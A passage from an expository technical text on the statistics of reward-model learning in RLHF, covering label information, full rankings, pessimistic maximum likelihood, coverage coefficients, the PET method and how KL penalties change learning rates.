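Logarithmic guarantees exist for data that a learner gathers as it goes. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared gap errors on all the pairs collected so far add up to at most 2e · ln(NT/δ), where T is the number of rounds and N measures how many reward functions the learner is considering. But the sum covers only those pairs, and after a bad start they may not include the ones that matter most. A small error on the collected data therefore does not guarantee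 a small loss of reward.

### Lopsided pairs teach little about the size of a gap

The information in a label, p(1 − p), is highest when people are evenly split and falls quickly as they come to agree.

| Reward gap | People who choose the worse response | Information per label | Labels needed, relative to a gap of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 30% | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| 2.2 | 10% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
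| 5 | 0.67% | 0.0066 | 38 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.000045 | 5,500 |

Lopsided pairs make it hard to estimate how large a gap is, but they are much less of a problem for ranking the two responses. About one person in 150 chooses the worse response at a gap of 5, and about one in 400 at a gap of 6. The probability that 100 people all choose the better response is 51% at a gap of 5 and 78% at a gap of 6, so it takes many hundreds of labels to tell the two gaps apart. But a single label is enough to show which response is better with more than 99% confidence, if both were equally likely to be better beforehand.

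The bound of Zhu and colleagues treats every label as if it came from a pair with the largest possible gap. Their constant C is proportional to 1/γ, where γ is the smallest amount of information a label could carry. If the largest possible gap is R, then 1/γ is 2 + exp(R) + exp(−R), which grows exponentially with R. (The lemma as stated has half this exponent, but the proof uses the full range.) Raising R from 0 to 5 multiplies the error bound by 38, and so the number of labels by 38², or about 1,400. This greatly exaggerates the effect, because even a dataset in which every pair had a gap of 5 would need only 38 times as many labels.

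Some dependence on the range is unavoidable. Shah and colleagues show that the worst-case error in the scores becomes infinite if the scores have no limit. But in more typical data, the dependence need not be exponential. Suppose the gaps in a dataset follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. About 16% of pairs then have a gap between −1 and 1, and the average label carries information of about 0.075, or a third of the maximum instead of a thirty-eighth.

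Chardon and colleagues work with this kind of data and measure error by the excess logistic loss. This loss depends on the predicted probabilities, so mistaking a gap of 9 for a gap of 10 adds little to it. For normally distributed features, they improve on an earlier bound by Ostrovskii and Bach, which grew only as the cube of the length of the weight vector. They also show that some exponential dependence on that length remains if features can follow less regular distributions.

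A learner that collects new comparisons can avoid lopsided pairs, in which one response is almost certain to win. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out that the error in a reward gap is roughly the error in the preference probability divided by the slope of the logistic function. At a gap of 5, an error of 0.001 in the probability becomes an error of 0.15 in the gap. Several earlier algorithms compared each new response with one from the reference policy. As the new policy improves, it wins nearly all of these comparisons, so they provide little information about how to improve it further.

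Their algorithm trains in stages and uses the policy from the previous stage as the opponent, so the two stay closely matched. It also explores responses that might win more often against that opponent, rather than ones that might have a very high reward. They prove that the number of comparisons needed grows only polynomially with the reward range, and they describe this as the first such guarantee for online RLHF. The algorithm doesn't help a developer who already has a fixed dataset full of easy pairs.

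### Full rankings and split pairs

When people rank K responses, developers can split the ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did. Or they can fit the whole ranking with the Plackett-Luce model, in which a person picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of picking a response is proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

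Zhu and colleagues show that both methods converge to the true weights and that fitting the full ranking is more efficient in large samples. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) explains that splitting keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking. The efficiency lost by splitting is easy to calculate when all K responses are equally good. The table gives the number of separate comparisons, spread evenly over the same pairs, that would be as informative as one ranking.

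| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth when fitted as a ranking | Worth when split into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Splitting short rankings into pairs requires only slightly more data. With nine responses per ranking, a developer who splits needs about 14% more rankings to reach the same accuracy. Treating the 36 pairs from each ranking as independent labels would make the standard errors too small by a factor of about 1.8.

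In simulations with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings, Zhu and colleagues found that the full-ranking fit had the smaller error, and that its advantage was larger with nine responses than with four. Their theorem for full rankings has an extra factor of K⁴ inside the square root, which suggests the opposite, but they think this factor comes from a loose proof. The simulated judges followed the Plackett-Luce model exactly, whereas real people may rank the bottom half of a long list carelessly. The paper cites advice to give people no more than seven options at a time.

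### What measurements show

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy as the share of held-out human labels it predicts correctly. This accuracy levels off long before the fitted gaps are accurate. Suppose all the pairs are like the running example, so that even a perfect model would predict only 70% of labels. If the errors in the fitted gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.85, the model ranks 84% of pairs correctly and predicts 64% of labels. Quadrupling the number of labels would halve the errors and raise the share of labels predicted to 69%. Quadrupling it again would halve the errors again but add less than one percentage point to that share.

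A more demanding test of a reward model is how much true reward it can help a policy gain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured this for between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges, so that they would know the true reward. This model labelled pairs of responses to up to 1,000 prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on these labels. For each of 128 new prompts, each small model picked the response it scored highest out of N, with N up to 8,192, and the researchers recorded the true reward at the best value of N.

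This peak reward rose very slowly with the number of comparisons M. For the smallest model, a curve of the form a + b√(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, and one based on ln M explained 99.0%. Curves based on √M and M fit much worse, explaining 80.3% and 57.1%. The pattern was similar when the researchers added Bradley-Terry noise, which changed 33.6% of the labels. If the √(ln M) curve is right, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by about 10,000, and the last tenth takes another 150,000.

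Aouad and colleagues explain the slow growth with a simple model. The best of N random draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in their model the learner has no information about any others, so the gain cannot exceed that of the best of about 2M draws. But a real reward model generalises to responses nobody has compared. The small models in the experiment had to do this because all the test prompts were new. The theory includes a parameter for how far data carry over between prompts, but it doesn't model learning from shared features.

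The result doesn't contradict the √(d/n) rate, which describes the error in the gaps, not the highest reachable reward. If there were a fixed best response, the reward should level off, with a shortfall of roughly 1/√M. The paper doesn't test such a curve directly, because the four it compares all rise without limit. If the reward did level off this way, half of the improvement would arrive by about 2,200 comparisons instead of 10,000. The close fit of √(ln M) suggests that gains continue for longer than that. These figures are still optimistic for a developer, who can't see the true reward and so wouldn't know which N to choose.

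### What changes for neural networks

When training changes the features too, the reward is no longer a linear function of the parameters. Zhu and colleagues extend their theorem to nonlinear rewards, but the extension adds an error term that depends on how sharply the reward function curves as its parameters change. This term does not shrink as n grows, so the theorem no longer shows that the error goes to zero. They do show that the true parameters would minimise the loss with unlimited data, but this does not guarantee that training will find that minimum.

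*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* replaces d with the logarithm of the number of possible reward functions. For a network with 6 billion 16-bit parameters, a crude count gives a logarithm of about 67 billion. The bound would then allow a typical gap error of more than 1 until the dataset reached several hundred billion labels.

Real reward models do far better than this with a few thousand labels, so the number of parameters is clearly the wrong value for d. Even the number of features in the last layer seems too high, since Li and colleagues reached 69% accuracy with fewer than two labels per feature. With so few labels and normally distributed features, plain maximum likelihood would usually have no finite solution. Their method limited the size of the weights, and a pretrained language model probably concentrates most of what people care about in far fewer directions. The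 theory doesn't provide a way to count those directions before collecting the labels.

The theory also assumes that some choice of weights reproduces people's preferences exactly. If none does, more labels bring the model closer to the best approximation on the pairs people compared, but some error remains however large n becomes. Chardon and colleagues note that the chi-squared result fails in this case too, so the effect of lowering δ may also differ from the figures above.

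## Why can a well-fitted reward model still choose badly?

A reward model can be accurate on nearly all the pairs in its dataset and still lead to a bad policy. Measures of fit average errors over those pairs, but policy training searches for the responses with the highest scores, and some responses score highly only because the model overrates them.

Suppose a reward model correctly scores one response at its true reward of 1. The response has 10 rivals, each with a true reward of 0, and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance that at least one rival scores above 1 is 21%. With 100 rivals, the chance is 90%, although the typical error is no larger. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It is a serious problem in RLHF because a language model can produce an enormous number of responses to any prompt.

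When training selects a policy by its fitted scores, the loss is at most the amount by which the reward model underrates the best policy plus the amount by which it overrates the selected one. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses this split to motivate its method. Developers can reduce the underrating by collecting comparisons of good responses. Overrating is harder to control because nobody knows in advance which policy training will select.

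### A counterexample with four responses

Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which a reward model fitted by maximum likelihood keeps choosing badly however many comparisons people supply. The case has one prompt and four responses, W, X, Y and Z. Each response's reward is a weighted sum of two features, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between W and X, and only one is between X and Y.

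Y is better than X by 1, so the single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring X, as in the example from *Iterative Data Smoothing*. The table shows typical scores when the comparison favours X and n is 10,001.

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1, 1 | −0.9 | 10,000 | 1.46 |
| X | 1, 0 | −1.0 | 10,001 | 1.36 |
| Y | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Z | 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |

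The scores are finite only because Zhu and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector to 2. The fit is very good by the usual measure, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.03 over the pairs in the dataset. But the fitted weight on the first feature is 1.36 instead of −1. A greedy policy, which always picks the highest-scoring response, therefore picks W and loses 1.0 compared with Z.

More comparisons of W and X can't correct the mistake, because both responses have the same value of the first feature. The expected loss stays at about 0.27 as n grows. The theorem states a weaker bound, a loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Its proof assumes n is above 500, but a direct calculation gives at least 0.26 for smaller n as well.

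Counting comparisons would not have revealed which score to distrust. W is one of the most frequently compared responses, and nobody has compared Z. But all of W's comparisons were with X, and W's lead over Z depends on the single vote between X and Y.

The example is artificial because the dataset contains only one comparison of X and Y, no matter how large the dataset grows. If even 1% of the 10,001 comparisons had been between X and Y, maximum likelihood would almost never have made this mistake. But real datasets contain many features that people have rarely compared. If 20 poor responses could each be ranked first because of a separate vote like this one, the chance of at least one misleading vote would be 99.8%.

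### Scoring each policy by its worst plausible reward

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose is pessimistic maximum likelihood. It has four steps:

1. Fit the weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. Build a confidence set, which contains all the permitted weights within a distance f of θ̂. Both the distance and f come from the error bound in the previous section, so the set contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ.
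3. For each policy, find the lowest average reward that any weights in the set would give it.
4. Choose the policy for which this lowest reward is highest.

In the counterexample, we can approximate these steps by using a separate 95% limit for each weight and ignoring the limit on the weight vector's length. A vote for X over Y would have less than a 5% chance if X trailed Y by more than 2.94, so the weight on the first feature could plausibly be as low as −2.94. The 10,000 comparisons of W and X put the weight on the second feature above 0.07. Measured from Y, the lowest plausible rewards are then −2.87 for W, −2.94 for X, 0 for Y and 0.07 for Z. The pessimistic learner therefore picks Z, which is the best response, even though nobody has compared Z with any other response.

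When the limits hold, each response's lowest plausible reward is at or below its true reward. W and X therefore score below zero, so the learner picks Y or Z and loses at most 0.1. It needs about 1,100 comparisons to have an even chance of showing that Z is better, and with fewer it would usually pick Y.

The general guarantee follows by the same reasoning. If the true weights are in the set of plausible weights, the chosen policy's true reward is at least its lowest plausible reward. The learner chose the policy whose lowest plausible reward is highest, so that value is at least the best policy's lowest plausible reward. The learner therefore loses at most the amount by which it underrates the best policy, and overrating no longer matters.

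### What coverage means

The size of the remaining loss depends on how well the dataset covers the best policy. Let z be the difference in features between the two responses in a comparison, and let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over the dataset. For a policy π, let u be the average features of its responses minus a fixed reference vector. The coverage coefficient is

c(π) = √(uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u).

This is the largest factor by which an error on the dataset can grow when the model scores the policy. A small coefficient means good coverage. With Y's features as the reference, the coefficient is about 1 for Z and about 100 for W and X. A typical error of 0.03 on the dataset could therefore grow to about 3 in W's reward, and in the example it grew to 2.4.

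With probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy satisfies

suboptimality ≤ C · c(π*) · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where π* is the best policy and C is a constant like the one in the earlier error bound. In the counterexample c(Z) stays near 1, so the bound shrinks as 1/√n. The coefficient for W grows as √n, which cancels out the benefit of more data, but W's coefficient doesn't appear in the bound. The lower bound that Zhu and colleagues prove for any method also grows in proportion to the coefficient they allow for the best policy.

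The reference vector matters because comparisons show only differences between responses. Without it, a feature with the same value in every response could make the coefficient infinite, even though that feature has no effect on the choice. The paper recommends using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that guarantees for choosing the policy with the highest fitted reward require good coverage of every policy the learner might choose, whereas a pessimistic learner needs good coverage of only one good policy. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a result of this kind for learning from preferences, showing that the learner can compete with any target policy the dataset covers.

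If the dataset doesn't cover the best policy, the learner can only be expected to do about as well as the best policy the dataset does cover. Suppose we added a fifth response, V, that had only the third feature. The true weight on that feature is 0.9, so V would be much better than Z. But no comparison varies the third feature, so V's lowest plausible reward would be low. The pessimistic learner would reject V and lose 0.8 in reward, even after millions more comparisons of W and X.

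Poor coverage may be common in practice. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) cites an earlier RLHF project in which the trained policy's responses were, on average, more than exp(25) (about 72 billion) times as likely under that policy as under the original one. It concludes that the coverage coefficient probably becomes extremely large in realistic cases. However, the ratio may exaggerate the problem for a reward model, because features can provide information about responses that never appear in the data, as they did for Z.

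### A pessimistic reward model in practice

For a neural network, developers can't calculate the confidence set exactly. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, approximate the idea with a fine-tuning method called PET. They start from an ordinary reward model and adjust it to minimise

V(best of N) − V(reference policy) + w · L.

V is the average reward that the current model gives to a policy, L is the logistic loss on the human comparisons, and w is a weight. The best-of-N policy draws N responses from a language model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

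In each training step, PET finds the top-scoring response out of N and lowers its score relative to a response from the reference policy. Lowering a score that the human labels support increases L, which limits how far it falls, but a score with little support can fall with little effect on L. The objective therefore favours the lowest relative score consistent with a good fit to the labels, without explicitly estimating uncertainty.

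Earlier methods of this type trained a policy and a reward model against each other, which can be unstable. PET avoids training a second model, because the best a best-of-N policy can do under a given reward model is pick the top-scoring response. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the resulting policy can fall short of any best-of-N policy that the dataset covers, provided the network can represent the true reward. The bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

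The experiments with PET used summaries of Reddit posts and Pythia models with 1 billion parameters for both the policy and the reward model, with N = 64 in the main experiments. A larger language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. With best-of-N selection for N from 16 to 128, summaries chosen by the ordinary reward model won 28.4% to 34.2% of the time, while those chosen by the pessimistic model won 36.6% to 39.2%.

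The more important test was whether training still needed a KL penalty, so the researchers trained policies with and without one, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Reward model | Win rate with penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

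Without the KL penalty, training against the ordinary reward model produced a nearly useless policy, while training against the pessimistic one produced the best result in the table. Moving far from the reference policy was therefore not harmful in itself. Xu and colleagues argue that a pessimistic reward model makes the KL penalty unnecessary, and that the penalty can rule out good policies.

The experiment supports the claim that pessimism can replace the penalty, but gives only weak evidence that it works better. Over two random seeds, PET averaged 41.4% and the ordinary method with a penalty averaged 40.5%. The judge preferred PET's summaries in 57.2% of direct comparisons between the two. The theorem also doesn't cover the policies trained with PPO. A best-of-64 policy has a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from the model it samples from, so PET was trained against a much milder search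 than the one that reached a divergence of 114.

The other dataset was IMDB film reviews, where the model had to continue a review in a positive tone. The same language model produced the preference labels and scored the results, so the true reward was known. PET scored 98.3% in one run, compared with 95.0% for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. PET's average over two seeds was 96.1%, which implies that its other run scored 93.9%, below DPO.

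Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty as a rough form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. But the penalty depends on how likely a response is under the reference policy, not on how uncertain the response's reward is. In the counterexample, if the reference policy produced all four responses equally often, the penalty for always picking W would equal the penalty for always picking Z. The penalty could make the policy less extreme, but it wouldn't adjust for W's high score depending on one vote.

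### When pessimism chooses worse

Pessimism isn't the best rule for every fixed dataset. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, analysed a simpler problem, in which a learner has noisy numerical scores for each of k options and must pick one. They compared three rules, which pick the option with the highest average score (greedy), the highest lower confidence limit (pessimistic) or the highest upper confidence limit (optimistic).

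Xiao and colleagues proved that all three rules have the best possible worst-case loss, up to a logarithmic factor. This is compatible with the counterexample because the two results consider different worst cases. Xiao and colleagues include problems in which the best option has hardly any data, and no rule can do well on all of those. Zhu and colleagues consider only problems in which the data cover the best response. The case for pessimism therefore depends on the dataset containing good evidence about at least one good response.

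In simulations with 100 options, the pessimistic rule did best when the data contained many observations of the best option or of the tenth best. The optimistic rule did best when the good options had fewer observations than the rest, because it favours options with little data. With two options, each rule won on half of the problems. As the number of options grew, and the well-observed ones were chosen at random, the pessimistic rule soon won on nearly all problems. It needs plenty of data on only one good option, whereas the optimistic rule needs plenty of data on all the options worse than some good one.

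Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule is close to the best on every problem. They justified pessimism by a different standard, which compares a rule's loss with the difficulty of estimating the best option's value. By this standard, the pessimistic rule is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the other two can do arbitrarily worse. The standard suits a developer who wants a small loss when the best response is well measured and will tolerate a larger one when it isn't. *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) similarly doubts that pessimism has a special role in general, but defends it for guarantees relative to a well-covered policy.

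*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) also raises a Bayesian objection to pessimism. It proves that a learner that has a prior and wants the smallest average loss should be greedy, picking the option with the highest posterior mean. Pessimism can do no better. If the prior on the first weight in the counterexample were normal, with mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior mean after the vote for X would be about 0.41, so W would look 0.41 better than Z. Picking W would be right on average over the problems that are plausible under the prior, but it is wrong here because the vote happened to be misleading.

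The objection follows from a symmetrical prior, but that prior is a poor description of what a language model can write. Most unusual strings of text are worse than ordinary answers, so a more accurate prior would itself favour familiar responses. A developer who trains one reward model may also care more about avoiding a very bad result than about the average result over many hypothetical problems.

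### How reliable are the uncertainty estimates?

The guarantee holds only if the true reward is at least as high as the pessimistic estimate, which is hard to check for a neural network. Many practical methods instead penalize a response according to how unfamiliar it is. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the internal features that a reward model computes for typical responses. A large prediction error indicates that a response is unusual, so they subtracted a multiple of the error from its score.

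The test was to choose among up to 512 answers to each school mathematics problem. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with all 512 candidates. With the penalty, accuracy was still 81.1% at 512. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

The choice of uncertainty estimate made a large difference. When the small network instead predicted the features of a randomly initialised network, accuracy at 512 was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the original method in the same test. Larger predictor networks had smaller prediction errors but gave lower final accuracy. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger networks also predicting the features of unusual responses too well.

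On BigBench-Hard, a harder set of reasoning problems, accuracy fell to 1.7% when the reward model chose among 512 candidates. Choosing the most familiar response without using the reward model gave 22.1%, and combining the two by penalizing unfamiliar responses gave 11.0%. The penalty helped but was too small to outweigh the reward model's errors. These results show that unfamiliarity can be a good warning sign, but it isn't a confidence limit, because a correct answer in an unusual style could receive a large penalty while a familiar type of mistake receives none.

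Yu and colleagues nevertheless make a reasonable case for penalising individual responses. They argue that methods that keep the whole distribution of selected responses close to the original can exclude good unusual answers along with bad ones. PET instead lowers scores that the labels don't support, but it still relies on training to find the overrated responses.

### Why online learners are optimistic

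An offline learner has a fixed dataset, while an online learner can collect more labels. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the standard advice is for offline learners to lower their estimates where data are scarce, even though the true value there might be high, and for online learners to raise theirs.

Suppose a learner knows each response's reward to within some margin, which can differ between responses. If it picks the response with the highest lower limit, it loses at most twice the best response's margin, whereas if it picks the one with the highest upper limit, it loses at most twice the margin of the response it picked. Under the second rule, an online learner gets new labels on its pick, so that margin shrinks and the learner either confirms the choice or moves on to another. An offline learner gets no such labels and could keep picking the same overrated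 response.

In the counterexample, an online learner that favours W and X could collect 20 more comparisons of X and Y, which would leave only about a 2% chance that X still had a majority. A pessimistic online learner might never collect them, because it would already have rejected W and X. Skipping them does no harm here, but the same pessimism would prevent the learner from discovering that V was the best response.

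*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) uses one objective for both settings. It fits the reward model by maximising

log-likelihood(r) + s · α · J(r),

where J(r) is the highest value that any policy could achieve under the reward r, and α is a positive weight. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, s is +1 online and −1 offline. Among reward functions that fit the labels about equally well, the online learner therefore favours one that promises a high reward, and the offline learner one that promises little. Like PET, the method doesn't need a separate estimate of uncertainty.

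A developer who collects labels in rounds can use optimism to choose which responses people compare and pessimism to choose the policy that users receive.

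## When can learning go faster than the standard rate?

The standard rate, at which suboptimality shrinks as 1/√n, applies to the hardest problems. Learning goes much faster when the best response is clearly better than the others. It can also go faster under a KL penalty, if the designer counts the penalty as part of the goal.

### A clear gap makes mistakes exponentially rare

To pick the better of two responses, a learner only needs the sign of the reward gap. After 100 labels in the running example, most labels favor B, the worse response, in about one dataset in 64,000. This mistake becomes ten times rarer with roughly every 26 further labels. The average loss is the gap times the chance of a wrong pick, so it also falls exponentially, from 0.028 after 20 labels to 0.000013 after 100.

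Most of this benefit disappears when the gap Δ is small. With n labels, the chance of a wrong pick then falls roughly as exp(−nΔ²/8), so a gap ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many labels for the same accuracy. The table gives the average loss when the pick is made by majority vote.

| Reward gap | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.000013 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
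| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0057 | 0.00000003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0048 | 0.0044 | 0.0031 |
| Worst gap for that number of labels | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0.0034 |

With a gap of 0.01, even 10,000 labels help little, although a wrong pick also causes little loss. The last row uses the gap that causes the largest average loss for each n, about 1.5/√n, and there the loss falls at the standard rate. Loss falls exponentially as data accumulate on a fixed problem, but only at the standard rate when we take the worst problem for each size of dataset.

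### The exponential bound for offline comparisons

Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, proved an exponential rate for fixed datasets in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their algorithm, RL-LOW, has four steps:

1. For each pair that people compared, calculate the share of votes each response won. Clip extreme shares to the range allowed by a known limit on the rewards, which rules out infinite estimates.
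2. Convert each share p into a reward gap, ln(p/(1 − p)).
3. To estimate the gap between any two responses, write the difference in their features as a weighted sum of the differences within compared pairs, and combine the estimated gaps with the same weights. If several sets of weights work, use the set that gives the least noise.
4. For each prompt, pick the response that leads or ties with every other response.

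The speed of learning depends on a hardness parameter, H. For a response that trails the best one by Δ, let v be the sum of w²/s over the compared pairs, where w is a pair's weight and s is its share of the dataset. The noise in the estimated gap is roughly proportional to √(v/n). H is the largest value of v/Δ² over all prompts and all responses except the best.

If every label compares A with B, then v = 1, and H is about 1.4 in the running example. If half the labels instead compare A with a third response and the other half compare that response with B, then v = 4, and the learner needs about four times as many labels to be equally sure that A is better.

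For all sufficiently large n, RL-LOW's average suboptimality is at most exp(−n/(cH)), where c depends only on the limit on the rewards. Chen and Tan also prove a lower bound showing that this dependence on n/H is the best possible in general. For each problem in a broad class, they construct a second one with the same features and comparisons but different true weights, and with hardness between H and 8H. Under any algorithm, the average suboptimalities on the two problems sum to at least exp(−n/(c′H)) for large n, where c′ is another constant.

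Both theorems bound the average loss over possible sets of labels. For a single prompt, every wrong pick loses at least the smallest gap, so dividing the upper bound on the average loss by that gap gives an upper bound on the probability of a wrong pick.

Pessimistic maximum likelihood doesn't automatically achieve this rate, because its designer has to choose the failure probability δ in advance. To match the exponential average, δ would have to shrink at a rate that depends on H, which can't be calculated without the true rewards. RL-LOW doesn't need this setting. It also has a bound on the average, proportional to 1/√n, that holds for every n.

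The exponential bound guarantees little for language models. It assumes each prompt has a unique best response, and H is set by the response, across all prompts, that is hardest to distinguish from the best one. Two answers that differ by a comma may have nearly the same reward, so the bound may not be useful until n is very large. Poor coverage also raises H. In the earlier counterexample with four responses, only the single vote between X and Y helps distinguish W from Z. This makes v equal to n, so n/H never rises above 1, however many times people compare W and X.

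### Why a KL penalty squares the error

A KL penalty speeds up learning even when responses are nearly tied, because it changes what counts as the best policy. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Its probabilities change smoothly with the reward, whereas a policy that always picks the top-scoring response switches abruptly when two scores cross. (Most papers on these rates write the penalty weight as 1/η, so their η is 1/β.)

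With β = 1 and the even reference policy used earlier, the regularised optimum in the running example produces A 70% of the time. If the reward model overestimates the gap by 0.2, the learned policy produces A 74% of the time and loses 0.0040 on the regularised objective. If it overestimates the gap by 0.1, the loss is 0.0010. Halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter because the objective is flat at its maximum, so a small move away from the optimum lowers it very little.

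Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. The regularised loss is at most 1/β times the squared error in the reward, averaged over responses from a policy that is optimal for some reward between the fitted one and the true one. Earlier analyses obtained only the standard rate because they discarded the part of the objective that produces the square.

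The benefit depends on how large the error is compared with β. Suppose the data cannot show whether A leads B by e or trails it by e. The best compromise is to produce each half the time, and the regularised loss is then

β ln cosh(e/(2β)),

which is about e²/(8β) when e is much smaller than β and close to e/2 when e is much larger.

| Penalty weight β | Loss when e = 0.1 | Loss when e = 0.01 | Improvement |
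|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.050 | 0.0050 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 0.043 | 0.0012 | 36 times |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.00012 | 96 times |
| 1 | 0.0012 | 0.000012 | 100 times |

For a nearly tied pair, the standard error is 0.1 after about 400 labels and 0.01 after about 40,000. Collecting a hundred times as many labels therefore cuts the loss to a tenth when there is no penalty, and to about a hundredth when there is a penalty with β = 0.1.

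When one response is clearly ahead, however, a penalty can slow learning. With β = 1 in the running example, the average regularised loss is about 1/(2n), or 0.005 after 100 labels, compared with 0.000013 for the majority without a penalty. The regularised learner has to estimate the size of the gap to find the right probabilities, while the majority only has to get the gap's sign right.

### How many labels the penalty saves

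Since the reward error shrinks as 1/√n, the loss shrinks as 1/√n while the error is larger than β and as 1/(βn) afterwards. The amount of data needed for a loss of ε is therefore proportional to

1/(ε · max(ε, β)).

Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved this formula for problems where a learner takes several steps in a row. Ignoring logarithms, the full sample requirement is Kh³ times the expression above, plus a smaller term, where K is the number of combinations of situation and action and h is roughly the number of steps that matter. The upper bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and the matching lower bound applies to the average. In the table, one unit is the problem-dependent factor, which is Kh³ in Liu's theorem.

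| Penalty weight β | Units of data for ε = 0.01 | Units of data for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |

For a loss of 0.01, a penalty weight of 0.1 reduces the requirement from about 10,000 units to 1,000. A weight of 0.01 does not reduce it, because the learner reaches that loss before the fast rate begins.

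Liu's simulations also showed the change of rate. On a small problem with h = 40, the average loss fell as 1/√n at first and as 1/n later. Between 100 and 30 million samples per action, it stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted curve. But the data were simulated transitions from one situation to the next, and the learner already knew the rewards. The theorem therefore supports the form of the trade-off but does not give the number of human comparisons needed.

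Zhao and colleagues' 2024 analysis covers comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. They show that if the learner is choosing among N possible reward functions, some problems require at least a constant times ln N/(ε · max(ε, β)) comparisons, for ε below 1/256 and β below 1/4. They state this lower bound without a failure probability.

### The labels needed before the fast rate begins

To reach the fast rate, Zhao and colleagues' algorithm collects comparisons in two stages. It first compares responses from the reference policy and fits a reward model, which gives an intermediate policy. It then compares responses from the intermediate policy and refits the reward model to all the labels. With probability at least 1 − 6δ, the final policy has a loss of order ε if the numbers of comparisons are proportional to

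- first stage: exp(R) · ln(N/δ) · D²/β²
- second stage: exp(R) · ln(N/δ) / (βε)

Here R is the largest possible reward, and D² measures how much larger the squared error on a single response can be than the average squared error on responses from the reference policy. The first stage brings every reward error below about β, the level at which the squared-error argument starts to help.

Ignoring constants, the first stage needs more comparisons than the second whenever D² exceeds β/ε. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that threshold is 10. For a reward with d features, D² is at best about d, so the first stage already needs more comparisons with 12 features. With 4,096 features, it would need about 400 times as many. The factor of exp(R) multiplies the number of comparisons in both stages, for the same reason that lopsided pairs weakened the earlier bounds.

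*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar threshold for fixed datasets of noisy numerical scores. Let Q be the product of the number of prompts, the number of responses per prompt, and a coverage coefficient, which is the largest factor by which the regularised optimum raises any response's probability above its reference value. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a pessimistic learner's loss is at most of order √(Q/n) until n reaches about Q/β², and at most of order Q/(βn) after that. These upper bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ, and the matching lower bounds apply to the average loss.

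With 100 prompts, 10 responses to each and a coverage coefficient of 2, Q is 2,000. At β = 0.1, the fast rate would begin only after about 200,000 scores. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the coverage coefficient can be as high as exp(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

### Logarithmic regret while learning

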